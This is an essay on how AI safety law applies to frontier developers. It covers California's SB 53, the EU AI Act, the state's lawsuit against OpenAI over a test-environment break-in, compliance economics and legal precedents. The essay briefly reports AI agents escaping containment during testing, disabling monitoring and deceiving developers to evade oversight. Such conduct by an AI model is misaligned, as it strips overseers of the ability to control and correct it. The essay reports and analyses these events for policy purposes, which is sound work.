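The threshold for a "critical safety incident" is high. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Harm from a catastrophic risk also counts, but such a risk involves more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. A model's deception of its developer to get around monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The incident OpenAI later disclosed, in which agents disabled its monitoring, is closer to this last category than the Hugging Face break-in.

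SB 53 could still apply to the break-in even though the break-in was not reportable, so Pho's headline goes too far if it means the law had no bearing on it. The reporting duty is separate from the duty to comply with a framework, and frameworks must cover catastrophic risks from internal use, including models "circumventing oversight mechanisms". If OpenAI committed in its framework to a particular kind of isolation or monitoring for its tests, failing to provide it could be a violation. This gives California a clearer way to regulate tests of unreleased models than the EU has under the AI Act.

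On 4 August, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and attorneys general from other states wrote to OpenAI that it had not checked whether its supposedly sealed-off test environment was sealed off. At the end of September, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served OpenAI with a subpoena. The announcement, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (California Attorney General, 2026), claimed that there is a legal responsibility to prevent cyberattacks during testing as well as after release.

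California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites California's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. The complaint alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The company's own rules are therefore still part of the case, as evidence that its assurances were deceptive. The Federal Trade Commission had already used companies' security promises this way in its data security cases.

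SB 53 could also matter indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law covers "unlawful" business practices and courts let plaintiffs use breaches of other laws to show unlawfulness. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* puts the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law at $2,500 per violation for each defendant, compared with a maximum of $1 million under SB 53. OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court treated 80 incidents as one violation each by both named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000.

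The state's other demands could cost OpenAI far more. It wants the company to give up profits from the alleged misconduct and wants a court order changing how OpenAI tests its models. Such an order might have to specify how well a developer must isolate a dangerous model, which SB 53 never does. It would bind only OpenAI, but other developers would probably study it closely.

Four days earlier, several nonprofit groups had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same Unfair Competition Law. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) alleges that no developer has a reliable method of controlling its systems. On that theory, a company could follow its framework fully and still act unfairly. IBTimes UK reported that no court had yet ruled on the attorney general's claims, and the nonprofits' suit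 had also just begun.

### What a jury may make of common practice

OpenAI's spokesperson told the Associated Press that the state had singled the company out over a challenge that every major laboratory had identified (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Under negligence law, showing that others in the industry have the same problem is not by itself a defence.

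In March 1928, two tugs were towing coal barges up the American east coast when a storm sank a barge from each tow. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed weather reports that would have led them to seek shelter. Most tug companies didn't supply receivers at the time, but in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), named after one of the tugs, Judge Learned Hand held the tugs' owner liable. He wrote that common practice is often a good measure of reasonable care, but that courts make the final decision because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged" in adopting an available device.

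Under Hand's later formula for reasonable care, a company is careless if it omits a precaution whose cost, B, is less than P × L, where L is the size of the possible loss and P is how much the precaution reduces its probability. Suppose that disconnecting a test environment from every outside network costs $5 million and cuts the chance of a $1 billion loss from 3% to 1%. The precaution reduces the expected loss by $20 million, so a developer that skips it is negligent even if none of its competitors take it.

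Nobody can calculate such probabilities reliably for a new AI model, so a jury would need other evidence, and published frameworks are an obvious source. If four of a defendant's five competitors promise to disconnect their test environments, this suggests that the precaution is practical and that the industry knows about the danger. The defendant's own framework can show that the company recognised both.

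California courts have long let juries consider an organisation's internal safety rules. In *Dillenbeck v. City of Los Angeles* (1968), the state's supreme court allowed a jury to hear about police rules on emergency driving in a case over a fatal crash. A plaintiff could also make a more ambitious argument based on California's presumption of negligence, which applies when someone violates a statute and causes the kind of harm the statute aims to prevent. Since SB 53 requires compliance with the framework, a developer's failure to follow it could trigger the presumption, and the developer would have to show that it had acted reasonably.

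That argument would have the odd result of putting the company with the more careful framework in a worse position. If two companies ran the same one-week test and caused the same injury, only the one that had promised four weeks would face the presumption. Also, most frameworks concern catastrophes, so their promises may be a poor guide to the care needed to prevent smaller injuries.

Frameworks can help defendants too. If all the large developers copy one another's documents, a defendant can present its thin framework as the industry norm. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, that norm doesn't decide the case, but a jury with little technical knowledge might still give it considerable weight. It makes most sense to use frameworks as evidence of which dangers a company could foresee and which precautions were practical, and to let the jury decide how much care was reasonable. The legislature left room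 for this in SB 53's findings, which state that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", beyond the transparency the law requires.

### The temptation to promise less

A company that faces penalties for breaking its promises has a reason to make fewer of them or to word them loosely. SB 53 accepts either "We will test every model for four weeks" or "We will conduct appropriate testing" as a description of the company's approach, but the second is much harder to break. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that the law sets a low floor because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

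Read literally, the 30-day rule would let a developer weaken its framework, release a model under the new terms the next day, and publish the change and its justification almost a month later. Until then, outsiders would be comparing the release with a framework that no longer applied.

American evidence law addresses a similar problem after an accident. Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that OpenAI responded to the break-in by promising "more isolated" test environments. A plaintiff in California generally can't use such later improvements to prove that the company had been negligent, partly because companies might otherwise avoid making repairs for fear of lawsuits. Promises made before an accident have no comparable protection.

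Revisions to developers' frameworks give mixed evidence. In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the dangers its framework tracks and reserved the right to relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Newsom signed SB 53 five months later, so the law's penalties are unlikely to explain these changes. In September 2025, Google DeepMind instead added harmful manipulation to its framework.

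Anthropic's revision of February 2026 fits the theory better. The company dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, less than two months after that commitment became legally enforceable. It also added regular public reports on risk. Anthropic gave competition as a reason, arguing that if one careful company paused, less careful ones might end up in the lead. The timing is suggestive, but competition alone could explain the change.

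The $1 million penalty is probably too small to drive such decisions. Lawsuits and bad publicity cost more, and specific promises make both more likely. But customers may prefer a developer with a detailed framework, and signatories of the EU Code have to meet its requirements whatever they publish in California.

A common minimum would reduce the temptation, because no company could gain by promising less. ARI proposed that a federal agency set formal standards, drawing on the industry's best commitments, and hold companies to them. OpenAI itself asked for stricter rules in August 2026. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, it wanted SB 53 to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security. OpenAI may favour such a rule partly because it would also cover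 its competitors.

California has so far chosen auditors instead. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* reports that Governor Newsom signed two laws in September 2026. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent audits of compliance with state law, and AB 1405 creates a register of auditors with rules on their independence. An auditor who examines several developers could notice that one company's "appropriate testing" takes four weeks and another's takes three days. The auditor can't make the second company promise more, but the comparison could make its vague wording harder to defend.

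### Can Washington override the states?

Federal law can displace, or "pre-empt", conflicting state law. In 2025, President Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge such laws in court, but it can't repeal them. Congress would have to pass a general override. The office of California Attorney General Rob Bonta says it has opposed three federal attempts to prevent states from regulating AI.

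On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed an accord committing the companies to "robust internal controls", according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The accord is voluntary, so it doesn't displace state law. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* contrasts this federal preference for self-regulation with the dozens of AI and privacy bills California's legislature had passed a month earlier.

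That same month, a bipartisan group of attorneys general was still urging Congress to regulate large AI models, and Newsom was calling for national rules. So no comprehensive federal law preempted SB 53 that autumn, and Bonta filed his suit in state court in November. If Congress passes a statute that overrides only state laws on AI frameworks, the Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law could remain intact.

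SB 53 allows federal rules on incident reporting to replace California's. The state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting rules are at least substantially equivalent to the state's. A developer that then chooses to follow the federal document violates SB 53 if it fails to meet that document's standards.

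## What does a developer do while the standard is unsettled?

A developer has to decide how much to spend on safety before any regulator or judge has told it how much the law requires. In economists' models of this choice, a little doubt about the law makes a company do more than the law requires, while a great deal of doubt can make it do nothing.

### Spending against an unknown requirement

The usual starting point is *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* (Calfee and Craswell, 1985), a US Federal Trade Commission working paper that led to a better-known article the next year. In one of its examples, a railway's sparks might set fire to neighbouring fields, and the railway has to choose its precautions without knowing what a court will later call reasonable.

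A simplified version fits an AI developer. The developer spends x million euros on testing for the sake of the law, beyond what it would do anyway. If x turns out to be less than the law requires, it pays a fixed penalty D. It therefore chooses the x that minimises:

x + D × P(required level > x)

The first term is the cost of care, and the second is the penalty multiplied by the probability of paying it. Suppose the penalty, D, is €60 million, the maximum EU fine for a company with a turnover of €2 billion. The developer's best guess is that the law requires it to spend €10 million on care, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve centred on that figure. The standard deviation measures the curve's width, and about two-thirds of the probability lies within one standard deviation of the centre.

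| Standard deviation (€ million) | Developer spends (€ million) | Chance of a penalty | Spending plus expected penalty (€ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0% | 10 |
| 2 | 14.5 | 1% | 15.2 |
| 20 | 22 | 27% | 38.5 |
| 30 | 0 | 63% | 37.8 |

If the standard deviation of the required spending is €2 million, a developer that spends €10 million has a 50% chance of falling short. Spending another million cuts that chance to 31% and saves €11.5 million in expected penalties. The developer keeps increasing its spending to about €14.5 million, where an extra euro reduces expected penalties by only one euro.

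With a standard deviation of 30, raising spending from €10 million to €11 million cuts the chance of a penalty by only 1.3 percentage points, which is worth €0.8 million. No extra million pays for itself at any level of spending, so the developer spends nothing and accepts the risk of a penalty.

The change from doing too much to doing nothing is abrupt. Spending peaks at about €24.5 million at a standard deviation of 14.5, declines to about €15 million at 23.4, and then drops to zero. Near that point, spending depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If the penalty, D, rose from €60 million to €80 million, the developer with a standard deviation of 30 would go from spending nothing to about €20.6 million.

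The chance of getting caught matters in the same way. If the regulator noticed only half of all shortfalls, the developer with a standard deviation of 2 would still spend €13.8 million, but the one with a standard deviation of 20 would cut its spending from €22 million to nothing. So weak enforcement does the most damage where the standard is vaguest. This is worrying for questions like whether the AI Act covers tests of unreleased models, where even lawyers disagree about the basic answer.

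*Probabilistic Compliance*, a legal article that offers an alternative to this kind of model, concludes that less uncertainty tends to lead to more compliance. That conclusion is more compatible with the model than it seems, because when the standard deviation falls from 20 to 2, the developer spends less but its chance of falling short also drops, from 27% to 1%.

### What the numbers leave out

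The bell curve is a simplifying assumption, and with a standard deviation of 30 it implies a 37% chance that the law requires nothing, which is not credible given Article 55. A more realistic curve would change the figures, but any sufficiently wide spread of possible requirements would have the same effect, because each extra million spent would buy too little protection.

A fixed penalty is also a strong assumption. Calfee and Craswell consider penalties that start near zero and grow with the size of the shortfall. A company that just misses the standard then pays almost nothing, so it has little reason to build in a safety margin, and they find that uncertainty about the standard can only push it towards too little care. The EU's 3% is a maximum, so the Commission could scale its fines this way. But they also show that a risk-averse company leans further towards too much care when it would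 have to pay for all the harm it caused.

The model also measures care in money, though a developer can easily spend €22 million on the wrong tests. And it assumes that the developer knows the odds, but a compliance team would struggle to say whether the standard deviation is 2 or 20.

Companies may not want the doubt removed. In the table, the developer with a standard deviation of 30 is slightly better off than the one with a standard deviation of 20, because it has stopped paying for tests. *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017) summarises research on when doubt hurts businesses. This depends partly on enforcement, since greater doubt harms a company if larger departures from the law are more likely to bring a case. A small agency like the AI Office has good reason to pursue the largest departures first, which would give developers a reason to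 ask it for clearer guidance.

Calfee and Craswell suggest two kinds of correction, changing the penalty or changing the announced standard. In the example with a standard deviation of 2, a regulator that wanted €10 million of care could announce a standard of about €5.5 million and rely on cautious developers to exceed it. But it would need to know how uncertain developers were about the standard, and it would look foolish if they took the lower figure literally and spent only that much.

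### How caution can raise the standard

So far the required level has been a fixed number that the developer doesn't know. Under Article 55, the level partly depends on what developers do, so one company's caution can change what the law later requires of all developers.

*Risk Aversion and Rights Accretion in Intellectual Property Law* (Gibson, 2007) calls this process "doctrinal feedback" and illustrates it with a documentary maker in Cleveland. She films a former factory worker singing two lines of a Bruce Springsteen song while holding a copy of *Newsweek* in front of the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame. American copyright law allows "fair use" of other people's work without permission, and she may well have a good claim to it. But the test is unclear and a court order could stop the whole film, so she buys licences for the song, the magazine cover and the building.

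When a court later decides whether such a use is fair, it looks at whether people normally pay for it. The filmmaker's licences become evidence that she needed them. The next filmmaker has a weaker claim to fair use and buys even more licences. Copyright expands without any legislature voting for it or any copyright owner lobbying for it.

The same thing could happen to the developer that spends €14.5 million where the law requires €10 million. If its competitors do likewise, €14.5 million starts to look normal to the regulator, and developers come to expect the law to require it. If they are still as unsure of the requirement as before, they add the same margin again and spend €18.9 million, then €23.4 million the round after. But common practice should reduce their doubt. If it halved the standard deviation each round, spending would level off just under €20 million, about twice the original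 requirement. In Calfee and Craswell's fuller model, a cautious company raises its spending by less than the standard rises, so the climb would be slower.

Feedback occurs only where the law treats common practice as evidence of what the law requires. Gibson finds little feedback in patent law, because judges there don't use licences to decide the overall scope of patents and are more sceptical about what licences prove. Article 55 is closer to copyright in this respect, since the Code defines best practice by what providers accept. Gibson also expects the effect to be strongest where use is easy to detect and the user has plenty of money and large upfront costs. A company about to release a model that cost hundreds of millions to train fits this description reasonably well.

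He proposes closer legal scrutiny of why people bought the licences. The AI Office could similarly scrutinise the reasons that signatories must record for their choice of safety measures. A developer that wrote "this test finds dangers the others miss" has given evidence about the state of the art, unlike one that wrote "everyone else does it".

An upward drift is less worrying here than in copyright, where each extra licence takes something away from the public. More testing may protect people, but it could also price out smaller developers, and developers may spend the extra money on whatever looks most impressive in a report.

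Companies that take risks have influence, just as cautious ones do, and *Risk Taking and Rights Balancing in Intellectual Property Law* (Asay, 2019) looks at the risk-takers. A filmmaker who uses the song without paying and wins in court makes it easier for others to do the same. A developer that tests for only one week and gets away with it may have a similar effect.

### How a lax rival can lower it

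A developer that sees a rival release a model after very little testing, with no reaction from the regulator, may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that the law requires less than it had assumed. If it lowers its estimate of the requirement from €10 million to €6 million, still with a standard deviation of €2 million, it spends €10.5 million instead of €14.5 million. The next company can then treat this developer's release as evidence of what the law requires.

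*Probabilistic Compliance* argues that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time, presumably because lawyers can easily sell a reading of the law to other clients once it has saved one client money. A regulator can respond by clarifying the law or, more surprisingly, by repeating that the law is still unclear. The second response would make sense for an AI Office that isn't ready to name a number but doesn't want developers to take its silence as approval.

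The "marginal-risk" clauses in some safety frameworks let a developer openly follow a lax rival. To do so under its April 2025 clause, OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the rival's.

The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy had a comparable clause. If another company passed a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own, reasoning that it would add little to the total risk. It promised that it would then acknowledge how large the total risk was and press the US government to regulate. Quotations from these policies need a date because companies revise them often. METR's *Published company policies*, an index kept by a nonprofit that evaluates AI models,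 lists version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy in February 2026, two more versions in April, another in May and then version 3.4.

There is some logic behind these clauses. If, for example, a rival's unprotected model raises the yearly chance of a serious attack from 1% to 4%, a second unprotected model might raise it only to 4.5%, since attackers already have the first. Strict safeguards on the second model would then add little protection despite their high cost to its developer.

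But four followers could each make that argument, and together they would bring the chance to 6%. Getting the first company to fix or withdraw its model would then help much less, because attackers could switch to another one. The least careful developer would in effect set everyone's safeguards. OpenAI limits the damage by promising to stay stricter than the rival, but its safeguards could still end up far weaker than the ones it originally required.

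Article 55 has no exception for a provider whose competitor did worse. CADE reports that in July 2026 the AI Office told signatories that these clauses were for exceptional circumstances and asked for appropriate safeguards. Digital Magazin describes stricter terms, under which a developer has to document which rival model it is using for comparison and which checks it will still carry out, and the AI Office can reject the evidence. The magazine adds that the office had no settled method for deciding whether a rival's model was less safe. CADE's account has none of this detail, so some of it may be the magazine's own interpretation.

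Even the short version puts some limit on when a developer can use its clause. Leading developers release models every few months, so if any weakly protected release were enough to trigger a clause, the circumstances would hardly be exceptional. A developer that relies on its clause would therefore need to show what was unusual about the rival's release. In California, by contrast, the clause is another way for a developer to promise less, because it is part of the framework the developer has to follow, and using it as written would arguably comply with the law.

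### Why developers might converge anyway

Caution and competition push developers in opposite directions, yet developers often adopt similar practices even when no penalty forces them to. The philosopher David Lewis offered an explanation in *Convention* (1969). People who want to match one another settle on one of several workable patterns, and each keeps to it because the others do. In Lewis's home town, the telephone company cut off local calls after three minutes. It didn't much matter who rang back, as long as they didn't both try, and it became customary for the original caller to do so.

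AI developers don't need to match one another in the way that callers or drivers do. Still, a developer that tests for less time than its competitors may attract the regulator's attention, and one that tests for longer loses sales. Here are some invented payoffs for a developer choosing between 20 and 30 days of testing, where higher numbers are better:

| | Rival tests for 20 days | Rival tests for 30 days |
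|---|---|---|
| Developer tests for 20 days | 3 | 0 |
| Developer tests for 30 days | 1 | 2 |

The developer does best by matching its rival, whether the rival tests for 20 days or 30. If p is the probability that the rival tests for 20 days, choosing 20 is worth 3p on average and choosing 30 is worth p + 2(1 − p). Choosing 20 is therefore better when p is more than one half. So a published document can lead developers to choose 20 without any threat, just by making them think that their rivals will more likely than not do the same.

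The economist Thomas Schelling used the term "focal point" for an option that people pick because they expect others to pick it. The law professor Richard McAdams argues that law often works by creating focal points. In 2005, he and the psychologist Janice Nadler tested the idea with a two-player game in which each player wanted the other to back down, but both lost badly if neither did. Players reached an outcome more often when a message pointed to it, even when they knew that a spinner had picked that outcome at random.

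If a spinner can do this, the Code surely can. It has official backing, most leading developers have signed it, and it publishes a figure of 20 business days. A company that thinks 18 or 23 days would be just as good has little reason to dispute that figure.

Cost has the same effect. Christoph (2026), in *The EU's Real AI Leverage Is Making Compliance the Path of Least Resistance*, describes a compliance team preparing its first report under the Code. The team can write a package for Europe alone or one that regulators elsewhere will also accept. If a shared package is cheaper than several separate ones, companies will choose it even where no law requires it. Christoph argues that this only works if regulators in one country can interpret results from evaluators in another.

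A focal point is much weaker when a developer gains by doing less than its rivals. If the regulator isn't paying attention and the faster company wins the customers, the 0 in the table becomes a 4. The developer then does best with 20 days whatever its rival does, and publishing a figure of 30 wouldn't change that. Developers will therefore probably agree fairly easily on how to write reports and which broad steps to take, but much less easily on anything that might delay a profitable model.

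### How similar are developers' policies?

The available comparisons fit that expectation quite well, but most of them compare documents, which show only what a company has promised or chosen to disclose.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compares each safety measure in the Code's third draft with the frameworks, model reports and other public documents of more than a dozen companies. For most of the measures, it quotes relevant passages from at least five companies.

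Stelling and colleagues' mapping shows that much of the Code had precedents in the industry, though they say it doesn't indicate legal compliance. Five companies out of a dozen or more is a substantial minority, and a relevant quotation can be much weaker than the measure it resembles. The study appeared in July 2025, the same month as the final Code, so the overlap can't be a result of the Code being in force. Companies had already been converging, influenced by one another's documents, voluntary pledges and perhaps the Code's earlier drafts.

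Voluntary pledges had a mixed record. Sixteen companies promised at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, last updated in December 2025, twelve companies had published one. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* accounts for the rest:

- Six had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI.
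- IBM had summarised its existing governance practices without publishing a framework for severe risks.
- Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

So 60% of the companies had done roughly what they promised, though they faced no penalty for failing to. These twelve include Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. Their documents share a basic outline, describing how the company will test its models for severe risks, protect them from theft, limit what users can do with them and hold its own staff to account. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2025 edition) found that companies typically plan tests during training as well as before and after release.

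Companies' frameworks share headings but differ considerably in what they put under them. Companies disagree about which dangers belong in a framework at all, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind did in 2025 over persuasion and manipulation. *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence*, a July 2026 preprint from Future of Being Human, compared companies' safety and compliance frameworks and also found that they prioritize different risks. Its author, Maynard, rewrote it from an AI-generated draft, and it is more useful for its argument than as a count.

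Other disagreements are harder to spot in a document. Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* (2026) points out that a developer also has to decide what "safe" means, which evaluation result counts as conclusive and when to stop testing. Companies don't have to disclose these as decisions, so two reports with the same headings can rest on very different judgments. Suppose two developers run the same biology test for 20 days and both models score 45%. One developer might treat any score under 50% as reassuring, while the other treats any score over 40% as a reason to delay the release.

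Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without telling developers which to make. Each developer in the payoff table could then see what its rivals were doing. That could help them converge, but it would also reveal which company had the laxest cut-off. Whether the others then copied the strictest company or the laxest would depend on what the AI Office did about the laxest.

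Some of the disagreement reflects scientific uncertainty. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) sorts unsolved problems into three kinds: experts disagree on the answer, AI practice conflicts with established risk management, or companies fail to do what experts already agree on. Publishing a code could help a lot with the third kind, because everyone knows what to do and only needs to expect that others will do it too. Where experts disagree, a code can get companies to adopt the same practice, but that practice may still be wrong.

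In October 2026, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* reported that progress in AI had outpaced several of the practices for managing its risks, especially because dangers now arise while developers are still building a model. The institute, which is part of the British government, wants to work out new, voluntary practices with developers. Developers could converge on its recommendations for testing during development, where the EU's rules are least clear. But if those recommendations differ from the Code's, developers will be able to choose between two official documents, and some will choose the one that is cheaper to follow.

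## How were vague safety standards settled in other fields?

Companies in other industries have worked for decades under duties as vague as those in Article 55. American businesses must keep customers' data reasonably secure. British employers must protect their workers "so far as is reasonably practicable", German nuclear plants had to match the "state of science and technology", and European factories must use the "best available techniques". Compliance officers can now apply all four standards, but each took a decade or more to become workable.

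### Data security, one settlement at a time

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress chose not to list the unfair practices. *CLE Materials for Confronting the Emerging Cyber Threat* (Center on Law and Security, 2016) reproduces a 2015 appeals court opinion, *FTC v. Wyndham*, that recounts the history. In 1914 a Senate committee reasoned that if it wrote 20 unfair practices into the law, people could invent others. In 1980 the FTC explained how it interpreted "unfair" in a letter to two senators, and in 1994 Congress enacted the core of that interpretation. To be unfair, a practice must cause or be likely to cause consumers substantial injury that they cannot reasonably avoid and that the practice's benefits do not outweigh.

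This test doesn't mention computers, but in 2005 the FTC began using the ban to bring cases against companies whose poor security had let hackers steal customers' data. In most cases, the staff investigated in private, and the FTC then published a complaint together with a settlement, called a consent order. Few companies saw a reason to fight, because settling required no admission and usually no payment. But a company that settled accepted years of supervision, and breaking the order could cost it up to $16,000 per violation.

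Solove and Hartzog (2014), in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy*, counted more than 170 privacy complaints since the late 1990s, about eleven a year. Of the 154 they reviewed, only six had no accompanying settlement, and only one case had produced a judicial opinion. These counts cover privacy in general, so fewer of the complaints concern security. A later study by DFRLab (2024) covers 47 cybersecurity cases.

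Solove and Hartzog argue that these settlements work like judge-made common law, although they formally bind only the companies that sign them. Chris Wolf, a leading privacy lawyer, told them he read every consent order as soon as the FTC issued it. FTC staff cited earlier complaints and orders in internal memos when they proposed new cases. Toby Levin, a former senior FTC attorney, said the agency aimed its orders at every company in a similar position. If an industry didn't take notice, the FTC might send warning letters or bring another case.

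By 2014 "reasonable" security had turned into a long list of things not to do. The FTC had objected to companies that stored sensitive data unencrypted, kept it after they no longer needed it, let users keep guessing passwords after repeated failures, left known flaws unfixed or didn't train their staff. One complaint faulted the phone maker HTC for having no process to receive reports of flaws from outside researchers. The FTC borrowed many of these items from industry norms and from the more detailed federal security rules for health and financial data. It also stopped relying on companies' own promises. In 2005 it accused the retail chain BJ's Wholesale Club of poor security, though the company had made no promise about security.

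Critics dispute the comparison with common law. *FTC Process and the Misguided Notion of an FTC "Common Law" of Data Security* argues that the FTC's procedure differs so much from ordinary litigation that its settlements probably contain different law from what courts would have made. This is a fair point, since a company with a good defence may still settle to save money, and its defence then never enters the record.

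The FTC's choice of cases creates another gap. David Vladeck, who had run its consumer protection bureau, told Solove and Hartzog that staff wouldn't bring a close case. The settlements therefore show what is clearly inadequate. A company can learn from them that it must change its default passwords, but more cases about gross failures won't help it work out how much better than that its security has to be.

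### Wyndham and LabMD

Hackers broke into Wyndham's computer systems three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, they took the payment card details of more than 619,000 customers, which led to at least $10.6 million in fraud. The agency alleged that at one hotel the user name and password were both "micros", part of the name of the company that developed the system. Wyndham went to court instead of settling, arguing that the FTC could not hold it liable without first making clear which security measures the law required.

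The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit rejected this argument in August 2015, partly because of what Wyndham itself had argued. Companies can demand "ascertainable certainty" about an agency's reading of the law when courts have to defer to that reading. But Wyndham had insisted, seven times by the judges' count, that the FTC had issued nothing that deserved deference. The judges concluded that they would be interpreting the statute themselves, so Wyndham was entitled only to fair notice of what the statute meant. That notice was sufficient if Wyndham could reasonably foresee that a court might find its conduct unlawful. The judges accepted that some cases would be borderline, but they didn't consider Wyndham's one of them, because the FTC had accused it of having no firewall at all at critical points.

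The judges also considered which of the FTC's earlier documents would have helped a company understand the law. They gave some weight to a 2007 guidebook for businesses, although it didn't say any particular practice was required. They also gave weight to earlier complaints, and used a table to show how closely a 2006 complaint against the payment processor CardSystems matched the one against Wyndham. Consent orders, however, "were of little use", because they admit no liability and mostly concern what one company must do in future. Lawyers like Wolf had been studying the orders as well as the complaints. On this reasoning, an industry learns more from a regulator's explanation of what one company did wrong than from the remedy the regulator negotiated with it.

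The Third Circuit never decided whether Wyndham's security was unfair. The company settled that December.

LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory, held out longer. In 2005 someone installed the file-sharing program LimeWire on its billing manager's computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with the names, birth dates and social security numbers of 9,300 people. A security firm called Tiversa found the file in 2008, tried unsuccessfully to sell LabMD its services, and arranged for the FTC to get the file the next year. The FTC filed its complaint in 2013. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint, but the FTC's commissioners overruled the judge in 2016. LabMD, which had gone out of business by then, appealed.

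In *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2018), another federal appeals court, the Eleventh Circuit, threw out the FTC's order. The judges assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's security had been unfair, but they objected to the remedy, which required LabMD to set up a security program "reasonably designed" to protect personal data.

The Eleventh Circuit explained the problem with the FTC's order against LabMD by imagining a hearing. The FTC accuses LabMD of breaking the order by leaving out some measure, x. LabMD's expert testifies that a reasonable program doesn't need x, and the FTC's equally qualified expert testifies that it does. The judge can't tell from the order which of them is right. If the judge orders x anyway, the FTC can return to ask for y and then z, until the court is running the company. The Eleventh Circuit suggested that a narrow order to stop employees from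 installing unauthorised programs might have been enforceable.

LabMD limits what an agency can put in an order but does not change the general duty of reasonable security. The FTC responded quickly. *New and improved FTC data security orders* (Smith, 2020), written when Smith headed the FTC's consumer protection bureau, describes seven orders from 2019 that still required a general security program but added specific safeguards for the failures in each complaint. These included yearly staff training, encryption and a system for installing software updates. The orders also required outside assessors to identify the evidence for their conclusions and senior officers to certify compliance every year.

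The FTC's orders used much the same language for more than a decade, until a court's objection to vague wording led to more precise wording within about a year. The minimum is now fairly well settled, but how far a company must go beyond it is not. DFRLab found that people were still debating in 2024 how specific such standards should be.

### "So far as is reasonably practicable" in Britain

In Britain, a court first explained what "reasonably practicable" meant, and the regulator added numbers later. A 1911 statute required mine owners to keep the roofs and sides of underground roads secure, but an owner could escape liability for an accident by showing that it had not been reasonably practicable to prevent the breach. When the side of a road collapsed and killed a miner named Edwards, his widow sued the National Coal Board.

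In *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), the Court of Appeal found for Mrs Edwards. Lord Justice Asquith explained that a mine owner has to weigh the risk against the money, time and trouble needed to avert it. The owner may leave out a precaution only if there is a "gross disproportion" between the two, with the risk insignificant compared with the sacrifice. The owner must do this weighing before the accident and prove its case in court, which the Coal Board had not done.

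Parliament used the same phrase in the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which covers nearly every employer in the country, and kept the burden of proof on the employer even in criminal trials. The Act also created the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which typically brings a few hundred prosecutions and issues thousands of enforcement notices a year.

The HSE first published general figures for tolerable risk in 1988, on the recommendation of a public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear power station. *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) extended the approach to other industries. The HSE treats a yearly risk of death above 1 in 1,000 as intolerable for almost any worker, and one above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for members of the public. It usually asks for no further work when the risk is below about 1 in a million. Between those levels, the employer has to keep reducing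 the risk until the next step would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

The HSE's checklist for cost-benefit analysis gives an example of how to value removing a risk. In it, a chemical plant with 25 years left to run has a 1 in 100,000 chance of exploding in any year. The benefit of removing that risk is the number of people an explosion would harm, times the value of sparing each of them (in 2003 prices), times 1/100,000, times 25.

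| Harm | People | Value per person | Expected benefit over 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 20 | £1,336,800 | £6,684 |
| Permanent incapacity | 40 | £207,200 | £2,072 |
| Serious injury | 100 | £20,500 | £512 |
| Slight injury | 200 | £300 | £15 |

The total is about £9,300. Under Learned Hand's formula for negligence, a company could refuse any precaution that cost more. The British test requires it to take a precaution unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to that figure. The HSE thinks a multiple above ten is unlikely, so it might be reasonable to expect the company to spend up to about £93,000. The company would probably have to install a £50,000 system that removed the risk, but not a £500,000 one. If a system only halved the risk, the limit would fall to about £46,000.

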